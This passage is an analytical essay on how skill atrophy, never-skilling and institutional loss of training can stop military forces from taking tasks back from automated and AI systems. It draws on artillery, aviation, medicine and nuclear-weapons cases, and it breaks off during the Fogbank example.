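# Skill Atrophy and Dependence as Barriers to Reversing Military Automation

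## What does it mean for a force to be unable to go back?

Military automation transfers tasks such as navigation, gunnery, flying and staff planning from people to machines. The machine is often faster, and once it does the work, people tend to stop practising it. A force that has lost a skill may be unable to take the task back from the machine, even when it has good reason to. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of practice in 1983 as an irony of automation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies her idea to today's AI agents. In *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Emelia Probasco of the research centre CSET examined what the growing use of AI could do to military judgment.

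A US field artillery crew that can plot targets by hand can keep firing, with a short delay, when its computer fails. *Last line of defense* (Gaylord, 2011) describes how Private Bronson Koeber plotted targets this way at a training centre in Washington State in May 2011. His section uses coordinates from an observer on the ground to work out where a howitzer should point. A computer, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), normally does this in seconds. When it fails, Koeber, who called himself "the fallback guy," pins the coordinates on a large gridded sheet and turns a steel ruler across it to get an answer in under a minute.

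Major Robert Blackman had spent his career on a howitzer originally designed without digital controls before he became an observer and coach at one of the Army's training centres. The units he watched there handled digital systems far better than he could. But once a system stopped working, "many units struggled" and he had to help them, he wrote in his master's thesis, *Do the U.S. Field Artillery's Current Doctrine, Training, and Leadership/Education Domains...* (2020). This is one officer's recollection, without a count, and a crew that struggles may still fire eventually. In the most extreme case, a crew cannot fire at all until the computer works again.

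### The terms

Manual competence is the ability to do a task to a usable standard without the automated system that normally does it. Koeber is slower than the computer, but he is competent because his plot falls within the 30 metres that the job allows. Without a standard, nobody can tell whether a unit is competent. Blackman, relying on a 2017 white paper, found no accepted definition of degraded artillery operations in Army or joint publications, and no standard level of proficiency. After that white paper, the Army raised its performance standards for manual gunnery, as *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019) reported. Manual competence also includes mental work. A writer for The Cove, an Australian Army website, worries that staff officers who let AI frame problems and generate options will gradually become supervisors of its output.

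Skill atrophy is the decline of a skill through lack of practice. Koeber's battery commander, Captain Rick Helton, called fire direction "a real perishable skill" and thought it had begun to slip after ten years of unconventional wars overseas.

Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire a skill because a machine already does the task when they arrive. The term comes up mostly in medicine. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on the training of doctors, suggests that never-skilling is harder to see than atrophy, because a test for deterioration will not detect that a skill was never learned. It also notes that direct evidence among clinical trainees is still missing. In the military, new drone operators may never learn to fly manually, because many drones now fly themselves well enough that manual skill matters less, as the Modern War Institute at West Point observes. Something similar may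 happen in artillery. In an online thread, *how has fdc changed over the years*, an anonymous sergeant wrote in 2015 that AFATDS, the artillery's fire-control software, sometimes rejects a firing solution that experienced gunners know to be workable, and that soldiers without manual schooling cannot give it the right guidance. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that never-skilling can hurt a crew even while the machine is running.

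Institutional skill loss happens when a force loses the instructors, courses, posts, manuals and equipment it uses to pass on a skill. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, distinguish it from the other two losses in a similar way: a doctor can lose a skill, new doctors can fail to learn it, or the whole profession can forget it. Equipment can disappear while people still know how to use it. Mark Hagerott, a former US Navy officer, notes in the Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* that the sea services all but abolished their older radio navigation systems within about a decade.

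A force is dependent on a system if losing it would drop the force's performance below what its mission needs. Because this depends on the mission, the same artillery battery with the same chart might be dependent in a fast duel but not when it has a minute to spare. Hagerott, a former chief nuclear engineer on a ship, considers it impracticable to rebuild the human skills needed to back up many systems on modern warships, though this is a judgment from experience and he offers no measurements.

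A fallback is the method a force uses when its normal system fails or is switched off. It can be limited to basic functions. Sailors on Hagerott's ship had a bypass around the advanced electronics, which they called the "Get-Home Box", that let them steer and run auxiliary propulsion with basic electro-mechanical signals. It could bring the ship home but did not let the crew fight with it. New equipment often has a fallback too. The maker of an automated mortar told Task & Purpose in 2026 that the weapon has a manual backup. Such a backup is useful only if the crew has practised with it.

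### Restoring, replacing, reversing, revoking

People use "going back" to mean different acts, and much of the disagreement about whether automation can be undone comes from confusing them.

A force can restore a manual fallback without giving up the automated system. Around 2009, the US Army's Field Artillery School began to teach less manual gunnery because AFATDS, the Army's digital fire control system, had become good enough for every situation. Then electronic warfare shut down systems in Crimea and Ukraine, and by July 2019 the school was putting manual methods back into all its courses, Sheftick reported. Students now plot on paper before they use the computer. Limpert, writing in an Army artillery publication in 2025, still treated digital fire control as the cornerstone of fast and precise fire support.

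Substitution replaces one automated system with another, so the task stays automated. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), by March 2026 the Pentagon had declared the products of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk and was working to replace them, while military planners were still using them. Switching to another company's model would change the planners' supplier without restoring any skills they had lost.

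In the strict sense, a force reverses automation when people take a task back from machines and doing it by hand becomes normal again. The artillery would have reversed its automation if the chart had become the everyday method and the computer the backup. By this standard, the return of celestial navigation to the US Naval Academy does not count, since officers still have GPS. A decision never to automate does not count either. Hagerott praises Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactors with expensive, highly trained crews instead of choosing a more computerised, labour-saving design, but those crews already had the skill, so Rickover had nothing to rebuild.

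Revocation is a commander's or government's decision to withdraw a system's permission to operate. People may then fall back on a slower method, bring in another machine, take over the task for good, or leave it undone. For example, the Navy's Aegis system can take control of a ship's weapons and fire on incoming missiles by itself. As a combat systems officer, Hagerott could stop it by turning a key that cut the firing signal. Turning the key takes a second and no skill, but if nothing replaces the automatic system, the missile keeps coming. Hagerott expects missile defence to keep needing machine speed.

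An officer may be able to turn a system off but have no other way to do its work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that organisations in general may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system while lacking a workable alternative to it. On this view, the important question is whether they could reverse the delegation in practice. The paper describes this outcome as avoidable and says that independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over can make stopping less disruptive.

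### The argument in five steps

Writers on the subject usually put the argument in a sentence or two. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) warned that people who oversee automated systems, in nuclear forces among others, might be unable to take control if their skills had atrophied. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes much further and describes an economy in which people "lose the skills needed to reassert command" and governments that have to rely on automated defence. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

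1. Automation ends practice.
2. Lack of practice destroys competence.
3. The loss spreads from individuals to the institution.
4. Rebuilding the skill takes longer than a commander can wait.
5. Therefore revocation stops being a practical option.

Each of these could be false while the others hold, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers can check whether automation ends practice by using training records to compare the hours crews spent on the manual method before and after the machine arrived. A force can also lose practice without automation. Helton and Blackman both blame the decline of artillery skills partly on years of counterinsurgency, when gunners were often doing other jobs. And practice can continue after automation. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) objects that research on deskilling treats the loss as a by-product of automation, when an employer can choose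 to keep workers in practice and accept lower output in the meantime. Armies do something similar in degraded-mode training, where units must do the task with their normal systems jammed, broken or switched off.

The best evidence that disuse destroys competence would come from testing the same people repeatedly with the machine off, after longer and longer gaps in practice, and comparing them with others who kept practising. A useful study would also measure relearning, because a decline in skill does not necessarily mean that competence has been destroyed. A gunner who has become slow may still meet the standard, and one who has fallen below it may recover after a weekend of practice with the charts.

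When the loss of a skill spreads to the institution, researchers can trace it through records of syllabuses, instructor posts, manuals in print and equipment in store. They should also look for retained expertise, meaning people or institutions, inside or outside the force, that kept practising the skill after the force stopped. An army that has closed its own course can recover the skill much more easily if an ally still runs one.

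Whether a force can rebuild in time depends on how long it needs to get from the order to a usable standard and how long the commander has, though people often discuss only one of these. Past restorations can show the time needed, while the time available runs from minutes in an air attack to years in peacetime. *AI Debris* (2026) gives reasons to expect slow recovery: an organisation that removes an AI system may lack skilled staff, tacit knowledge and confidence in human decisions. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this formally, assuming that learning requires some existing capability, that it requires practice, and that disuse causes forgetting. The model has a threshold near zero human capability, below which recovery takes far longer than institutions plan ahead. This result depends largely on the first assumption, which means that people who start near zero learn at a rate near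 zero. It is also the assumption a military has the best chance of escaping, by borrowing teachers from wherever the expertise survives. Only actual restorations can show how long real forces take, because the model shows only what follows from its assumptions.

The conclusion also assumes that the force can neither substitute another machine nor go without the task for a while. One could test this by looking at what commanders and governments did after they withdrew a system or an enemy took it from them. The strongest evidence would be a case in which a commander had the authority and a good reason to withdraw a system, but kept it running only because his people could not do the work. Such cases are hard to find because a withdrawal that never happens rarely leaves a record. The reason for withdrawing a system also matters. A commander may tolerate one that wastes ammunition, but he will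 switch off one that fires on his own troops, even if his crews cannot do the work without it.

### Other reasons not to go back

Lost skill is one of several barriers to going back, and the others are easy to mistake for it. *Superintelligence Strategy* conflates two of them. Its sentence about lost skills concerns the civilian economy, while its reason for the armed forces is that a modern force without AI "would be outmatched". That reason depends on what rivals have, so it would hold even if soldiers had kept all their skills.

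One way to separate the barriers is to ask whether a force with its manual skills fully intact would still keep the machine. Often it would. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* explains that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. More practice would not change that instruction. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Ukrainian drone modules that carry an attack through its "last mile" after electronic warfare has cut the operator's link. Even a skilled pilot cannot fly a drone that no longer receives his signal, so in this case autonomy is the fallback for manual control.

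Cost also makes automation hard to reverse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the Pentagon's Replicator programme, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones for far less than conventional aircraft would cost. A force that wanted to return to crewed aircraft would have to buy them. Competition between states also discourages reversal, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes that each nation should insist on its adversaries keeping human control of their weapons. That would require negotiation, which retraining cannot replace.

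Posts are the barrier most closely tied to skill. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Protecting Our Warrior Ethos Tomorrow* suggested in 2018 that autonomous machines could make up for a shortage of volunteers. In fiscal 2023 the US armed forces missed their recruiting targets by about 41,000 people, according to an Army artillery article on DVIDS, the military's media service. If machines fill the empty posts, a later commander who wants people to do the task again will have to find them before anyone can train them.

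## How quickly does a skill fade once a machine does the work?

The idea that automation weakens the people who are supposed to back it up comes from industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries, where an operator sits in a control room, watches computers run the plant and steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate every task they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary set that includes the hardest ones, and gets little help in doing them.

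### From operator to monitor

The operator now watches the automatic system, and when it fails he calls someone more experienced or takes over himself. He needs manual control skills to take over and an understanding of the plant to find the fault. Bainbridge argued that both fade, for different reasons.

An experienced operator can bring a temperature smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far the other way, and makes the temperature swing around the target. Bainbridge thought the sense of how much to adjust, and when, suffers most when people stop practising. A former expert who takes over a malfunctioning plant after months of watching may therefore set the process swinging at a time when he needs more skill than usual. He then has to wait for the result of each adjustment, and he cannot easily tell whether a bad reading comes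 from the original fault or from his own clumsy correction.

Knowledge of the plant fades because people recall best what they use often. Operators also build this knowledge by controlling the process and seeing the results, so Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace hands-on practice. The automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and she warned that nobody could expect later generations to have the same skills, a problem now called never-skilling.

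Someone who takes over suddenly from a machine lacks a feel for what the process is doing, however much he has practised. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish among an expert who has not followed the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the machine, and a reviewer whose competence has declined. Any of these problems could make a handover go badly, but refresher training in the manual skill remedies only declining competence.

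A machine that often needs help keeps its operators in practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI safety researcher, built a model with a similar result. In their model, an organisation uses an automated checker to find errors and decides how much to spend on keeping its human checkers in practice. The better the automated checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches while it is working, so the organisation spends less on skill. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors in normal operation, compared with 86.8 per cent for the organisation with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker keeps no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, the organisation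 detects only 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. The managers in the model foresee this loss of skill and accept it. The percentages depend on values that the paper assumes, and they give little idea of how large the effect is in practice.

Workers may also maintain their skills by practicing without permission. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

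### How large is the loss?

Bainbridge gave no rate of decline, but psychologists have estimated one from studies in which people learn a task, stop doing it, and are tested again later. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 such results covering 8,719 people. They expressed each as an effect size, which is the change in average score over the gap divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). An effect size of −1 means the average person after the gap does about as well as someone at the 16th percentile of the newly trained. The average across all gaps was −0.95.

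*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) repeated the analysis on studies from the same period but included only skills with a physical component. The table compares the 1998 figures with Tatel's figures for accuracy. Brackets show the number of results behind each figure.

| Time without practice | All skills, 1998 analysis | Physical procedures, accuracy only, 2023 analysis |
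|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 0.02 (3) | included in the next row |
| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The loss does not grow steadily with time in either column. In the 1998 figures, people seem to lose less in two months than in one week, probably because each row draws on different studies of different tasks. The two analyses differ sharply on the first week, but both show a loss of about one standard deviation after six months to a year. Both have very few results for longer gaps.

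Arthur and colleagues' abstract gives an effect size of −1.4 for a gap of a year. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person after such a gap scores below about 92 per cent of the newly trained, which is a large loss. Arthur and colleagues also wrote that people performed at less than 92 per cent of their earlier level after a year, which makes the loss sound small.

Tatel then added later studies, many of them from medicine, and estimated a monthly rate. The fitted line for accuracy starts at −0.25 standard deviations and falls by about 0.08 for each month without regular use, reaching −0.72 at six months, −1.18 at a year and −2.12 at two years. Speed declined by about 0.06 a month. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), also reports that people lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed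 they had gained after about 13.

These averages cannot predict when a particular crew will fall below its standard. Nearly half of the gaps in Tatel's data were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. The length of the gap explained about 14 per cent of the variation in results for accuracy and about 5 per cent for speed, so most of the variation must come from something else, such as the task, the training or the test method. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) concludes that there is still no definitive answer to how much skill people retain. A loss measured in standard deviations also doesn't show whether a crew still meets a military standard. A crew trained far beyond what the job needs can lose a full standard deviation and still pass. Arthur and colleagues cite a study of soldiers taking apart and reassembling the M60 machine gun,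 in which those who kept training for longer after first getting it right forgot less.

The averages should also be applied to automation with care, because Arthur and colleagues counted only gaps in which people did not practise at all and excluded studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads. Someone who supervises a machine still sees the task every day and may take over now and then. Tatel found that occasional chances to perform a task slowed the loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations a month, which is large next to the average decline of 0.08. A force that automates a task but still does it by hand a few times a year should therefore lose skill more slowly than one that stops completely.

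### Which tasks fade fastest?

In the 1998 analysis, performance after disuse declined more on cognitive tasks, which need problem solving or decisions (average effect size −1.15), than on physical tasks, which need strength or coordination (−0.75). If this holds for soldiers, they should remember how to load a gun by hand better than how to work out where to aim it. But people can rehearse cognitive tasks mentally, which the analysis did not account for, so an officer who keeps working through plans in his head may retain more skill than the average suggests.

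The data are weakest on some of the tasks that automated staff work would affect. Arthur and colleagues sorted their results by whether the task was physical or cognitive, whether it was realistic or artificial, and whether researchers had measured speed or accuracy. They had no results for speed on realistic cognitive tasks, such as when a staff officer has to produce a plan quickly without AI.

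They also found a much larger loss for accuracy (−1.00) than for speed (−0.32). In Tatel's larger set of physical skills, the monthly rates were close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The two are hard to compare partly because people can trade speed for accuracy. A gunner who is out of practice might plot as accurately as before by taking more care over his chart, and only timing him would reveal the decline. A test of manual fire direction therefore needs to measure both speed and accuracy.

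The US Army has tried to predict the loss task by task. Hagman and Rose's 1983 review was among the work that led later researchers to expect people to retain physical and cognitive tasks differently. *Measuring Learning Transfer*, a study of Navy training by the research organisation CNA, describes how the US Army Research Institute sorted tasks by the kind of mental processing they require, to work out how fast soldiers forget them. In *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills*, Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues (1985) checked the User's Decision Aid, which projects how far proficiency on a task will drop over twelve months, against data on what soldiers had retained. This projection is more useful to a commander than a general average because commanders need to know which tasks a unit will forget first. However, it covers only one year, and automated systems can stay in service for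 decades.

### Why do the pilot studies seem to disagree?

Airline pilots resemble soldiers who supervise a machine, because they let automation do much of the flying and take over when they have to. Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator in 2014 and, according to Gan and Gan's summary, found that those who relied on automation had kept their control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires. Such a pilot might hold the aircraft steady but lose track of where he is or what he should do next.

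In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected long-haul and short-haul airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, following the instruments closely down towards the runway. Gan and Gan report that recent flight practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school. Long-haul crews get less of this practice than short-haul crews because their flights are longer and they make fewer landings. Ebbatson and colleagues had also found in 2010 that pilots' manual handling was related to their recent flying.

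Hand flying can decline without practice and still hold up better than the thinking that goes with it, so the two studies' results are compatible. Casner and colleagues compared different skills, and their result seems to suggest that hand flying survives automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared different pilots on hand flying alone, and their result seems to suggest that it declines. The difficulty of the test probably also matters. A precision approach exposes small errors of timing and correction, and Bainbridge expected that kind of control to suffer most. A pilot who has lost some of that control might still fly well enough on an easier test.

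Neither study establishes how much skill automation removes, because pilots who fly by hand more often may be better at it for other reasons, such as enjoying it or having had better instructors. Regulators also lacked good data on practice. In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots did so. The argument's first premise, that automation ends practice, was therefore hard to check even in a heavily regulated industry.

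If gunners are like these pilots, recent practice is a better guide to their performance than total experience, so a force might not be able to rely on its veterans just because they have thousands of hours behind them.

### What happened to doctors who had used AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that doctors at several Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced such a system. Gan and Gan report that doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

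The study is valuable because it measured how doctors performed without AI after they had got used to working with it. But it was observational, and the researchers did not assign doctors or patients to AI at random. The patients examined without AI after the change may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may have been busier or put less effort into examinations without the system. Gan and Gan point out that the study cannot by itself separate loss of skill from effort, the mix of cases or other conditions.

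Having the same doctors work without AI for some weeks could separate the two causes. If detection recovered within days, the doctors had probably just got used to looking less carefully, but if it took months, they had probably lost skill. When a commander switches off a system, the cause makes no difference to how his troops perform on the first day, but it greatly affects how long the problem lasts.

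Experiments on AI and learning study people who are acquiring a skill, so they do not measure how an expert's skill declines over years. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that AI assistance can affect how people learn a programming library, and that the outcome varied with how they used the AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also mentions early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have lower brain connectivity. This does not show that they can no longer write an essay without the model. Testing that would require taking the model away and marking the essays they then write.

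### How quickly does a lapsed skill return?

The strongest reason to doubt that disuse destroys competence is that people usually relearn a lapsed skill faster than they first learned it. Psychologists call the effort saved "savings". *Retention of Skilled Search after Nine Years* tested people who had learned to search displays for particular letters and digits, then gone nine years without practice. They had lost very little speed, their search rates had not dropped, and they showed equivalent savings on the two tasks tested. These were simple laboratory tasks, so the study shows that some skills last very well but not that fire direction would.

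Earlier learning can also help people retain a skill even if it gives them no advantage on a test at the end of a course. Arthur and colleagues describe work by Bahrick (1979) in which people with previous training kept more of a skill over the long term than those without it, although both groups were equally proficient when the course ended. A former chart plotter and a new recruit may get the same mark after a two-week refresher, but the former plotter may retain much more of the skill a year later.

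Relearning also makes the loss harder to measure, because every test gives some practice. If researchers average ten attempts after a long gap, the later attempts reflect some recovered skill, so the loss looks smaller than it was. For this reason, *Procedural skill retention and decay* recommends separating retention from relearning. Military planners need both figures, because a crew that loses its computer during a fire mission has to rely on its first attempt, while a crew with a quiet day ahead has time to recover some of its skill through practice.

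Recovery is not always quick. Tatel cites a 1999 study by Henik and colleagues, which found that skills such as operating a tank's gunner position or missile launcher declined without practice and that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore them. For a shorter lapse, US nuclear power rules require a licensed reactor operator who has not worked the required shifts in a quarter to complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before resuming. The 40 hours is a regulatory requirement rather than a measured recovery time, and these operators also pass a test every year.

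Even a force that relearns quickly is exposed at the start. Gan and Gan give an example in which an organisation loses 10 per cent of its capability each period and new training takes four periods to take effect. Capability falls for three periods before the training helps, leaving 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 per cent, of the original level. If the job always requires a capability of at least 1, the organisation must have 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372, on the day the machine fails, which is 37 per cent more than the job requires. A shorter course or slower forgetting would reduce this margin.

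Newcomers need the full original course, so turnover may matter more than forgetting. Right after a force automates a task, nearly everyone on the crew has been trained to do it by hand and could probably relearn it fairly quickly. If a fifth of the crew leaves each year and the replacements never learn the manual method, only about a third of the crew will have anything to relearn after five years. Recovery would then be much slower, even if the remaining veterans had forgotten nothing. The near-zero learning rate in *The enrichment paradox* describes veterans poorly. It fits recruits better, though it may still be too low for those with a good instructor.

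### How far do these results apply to combat?

Tatel's data include a category that covers both military and transport tasks. Accuracy in this category declined more slowly than on laboratory tasks, by 0.16 standard deviations a month, though the category contributed only 66 results. This suggests that general averages, which include many artificial laboratory tasks, make soldiers' accuracy seem to fade faster than it does. Tatel found no reliable difference between the two kinds of task in how quickly speed declined, and speed is often what a crew under fire needs most.

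Other findings suggest that people could perform an unpractised skill worse in combat than in a peacetime test. In the 1998 analysis, the average effect size was −0.94 when the later test used the same place and procedure as the training, and −2.07 when the conditions had changed. The second figure is based on only four results, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. But the direction makes sense, since familiar surroundings help people remember, and a gun position under attack is very different from a classroom.

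An airline pilot still flies every month, and a doctor who uses AI still handles the instrument in every examination, but some soldiers practise less often. Arthur and colleagues give the example of military reservists, who may have formal training only once or twice a year but are expected to need little refreshing when they are called up. Reservists could therefore lose more skill than the pilots in these studies did, even on tasks that no one has automated. Much combat work also depends on teams. An artillery battery's fire, for example, depends on an observer, a plotter and a gun crew passing information to each other. One new plotter might slow everyone else down, or a practised crew might cover for him. Arthur and colleagues listed the decay of team skills among the subjects that still needed research.

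The skills needed to operate the automated system can fade too. *The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills* (Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues, 2007), a study of an Army digital command system, reported that people commonly believe digital skills are highly perishable but that few data existed on how perishable they are. A unit that practises neither the manual nor the digital method may be poor at both, so comparing its manual performance with that of a crew recently trained on the digital system would overstate the machine's advantage.

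For some tasks, how quickly people forget does not matter, because they could never do them fast enough. Bainbridge argued that when a failure develops within seconds, a plant needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the plant if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The same would apply to missile defence if, as Hagerott expects, it continues to require responses faster than people can give.

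Where people have time to act, they can partly make up for lost skill by being more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation that detected 21.5 per cent of errors when its checker failed could raise this to 50.6 per cent without extra training by letting its false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 per cent. For a doctor, a false alarm usually means a closer look or an unnecessary biopsy, but an air defence crew that accepted more false alarms would fire on more friendly aircraft.

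## How does a skill disappear from a whole institution?

A force can lose the means to teach a skill while many of its veterans can still perform it. The loss may therefore go unnoticed for years, until a commander needs the skill and finds that the people who had it have left.

### How the loss spreads

A likely first step is a cut in training hours. A course has limited time, and a new machine needs some of it, so instructors spend less on the manual method. The Field Artillery School made this kind of cut around 2009. Students still learn the method, but they practise it less and forget it sooner. At this stage the force can recover the skill by restoring the hours.

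The experienced instructors then retire, and their successors, who learned on the shorter course, can demonstrate the procedure but have rarely used it when something went wrong. Examiners have a good reason to drop the task from their tests, since it seems unfair to fail students on something they barely covered. Without a test, units have less reason to practise, and the force stops collecting the scores that would reveal a decline.

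Equipment and specialist posts disappear next. Plotting tools cost money to store and inspect, so a supply officer can save money by getting rid of any that nobody has signed out for years. Closing the posts also saves money, but it ends a career path, and an ambitious sergeant will not specialise in a skill that leads to no promotion.

Finally, officers who never learned the skill reach senior command. They may be unable to judge whether a unit's manual backup would work or how long retraining would take. A similar problem arose when the US government refurbished its B61 nuclear bombs. Air Force officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that their project officer lacked the technical and managerial expertise to oversee the work. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the Air Force raised no concerns about missing tests until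 most of the testing was over and full production was close. GAO did not trace the officer's lack of expertise to automation or to a closed course, so the case illustrates only what can happen when an overseer cannot judge the work.

This sequence is a reasoned outline, and a real force might skip a stage or go through them in a different order. Each step can make sense on its own, so a force may lose the skill without anyone deciding to give it up.

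Some requirements should also be dropped. In the B61 programme, engineers working from 1960s specifications tried to develop a new material that would work under every condition listed, which added $11 million to the cost. The military no longer needed the material to work under one of those conditions, but Strategic Command took two years to tell the engineers so and another two to change the requirement.

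### A worked example of loss and rebuilding

Suppose that everyone in a hypothetical force knows a manual skill when training stops, and that 20 per cent of members leave each year, trained and untrained alike. Even if nobody who stays forgets the skill, 80 per cent of the force knows it after one year, 64 per cent after two, about 33 per cent after five (0.8⁵) and about 11 per cent after ten (0.8¹⁰).

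The force then reopens its school and trains 1,200 people a year. The trained group is small at first, so few of its members leave and each class adds to the total. As the group grows, more of its members leave each year. At 6,000 people, or 60 per cent of the force, it loses 1,200 a year, as many as the school trains, and stops growing. This long-run level is the school's yearly output divided by the share of trained people who leave each year (1,200 ÷ 0.2 = 6,000).

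The table shows the trained share of the force for schools of three sizes.

| Years after the school reopens | 600 trained a year | 1,200 trained a year | 2,000 trained a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% | 71% |
| 10 | 28% | 55% | 90% |
| Long-run level | 30% | 60% | 100% |

To restore the skill throughout the force, the school has to train as many people as leave, which is 2,000 a year. Even then, it would take ten years before 90 per cent of the force had the skill again. Temporary extra classes would get it there sooner, but the share would drift back to 60 per cent once the school returned to training 1,200 a year.

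Forgetting further reduces the number of skilled people a school can sustain. If another tenth of the trained group loses the skill each year for lack of practice, the group loses 30 per cent of its skilled people a year, and a school that trains 1,200 a year can sustain only 4,000.

But a force rarely needs everyone to have a skill. If it needs 3,000 chart plotters and 20 per cent of them leave each year, it has to replace only 600 a year, and the same school has capacity to spare. A planner should therefore compare the size of the course with turnover in the posts that need the skill, not in the whole force. Keeping people in those posts longer also helps, because at 10 per cent turnover the force would need only 300 new plotters a year.

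The school also needs instructors, who have to come from the people who still know the skill. After ten years without training, this force has about 1,070 candidates. After twenty years it has about 115, and many of them would probably be senior people with other jobs.

### What manuals leave out

If nobody is left to teach a skill, a force can try to learn it from old manuals. How well this works depends on how much of the skill people were able to write down. Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing these weapons relies heavily on tacit knowledge, which resides in people instead of in words, equations or diagrams.

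Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a distinction between tacit knowledge and explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, store and copy. A table of firing data is explicit knowledge, while knowing which of two doubtful readings to trust is largely tacit. A newcomer usually learns that judgment by working beside someone who already has it.

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much of the work was of this kind. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicists expected the difficulty to lie in producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that would design the bomb, because he thought the job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the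 physicists had not taken seriously enough.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stops and no new generation learns from the old one, nuclear weapons will have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Anyone who resumed the work would partly have to reinvent the weapons instead of copying them, but would still know that a bomb is possible and have the published physics.

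Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats this erosion of tacit knowledge as desirable because it would help make disarmament hard to reverse. He also lists the unravelling of materials, competencies and institutions, so on his account a state that wanted to give up nuclear weapons for good would have to do more than let its designers retire.

Training can continue in a different form after the real activity has ended. After the United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, its weapons scientists used simulations to train a new generation to maintain devices they could not test (Gusterson 2005). Gusterson writes that even choosing a new epoxy for an ageing weapon can make design teams fear that the weapon will no longer work. Simulations kept the profession going but did not give its members the same confidence as real tests.

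Many manual military skills probably depend less on tacit knowledge than bomb design does. Someone can write down the steps for plotting a target on a chart, and a novice can check his answer against a known one. It is harder to write down the skill of Bainbridge's plant operator, who knows by feel how far to adjust a temperature. A force should find it easiest to recover a skill from written instructions when its experts could explain what they were doing and learners can recognize their own mistakes.

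### Fogbank, a material the United States had to learn to make again

The United States stopped making a classified material code-named Fogbank, and later needed more of it for the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles. This case has the best figures for time and cost, but it concerns the production of a material rather than the skill of operators, and no machine took over the work.

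The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 in 2000. By then, GAO found, the agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, almost all the staff with expertise had retired or left, and the production plant was gone except for a small pilot plant.

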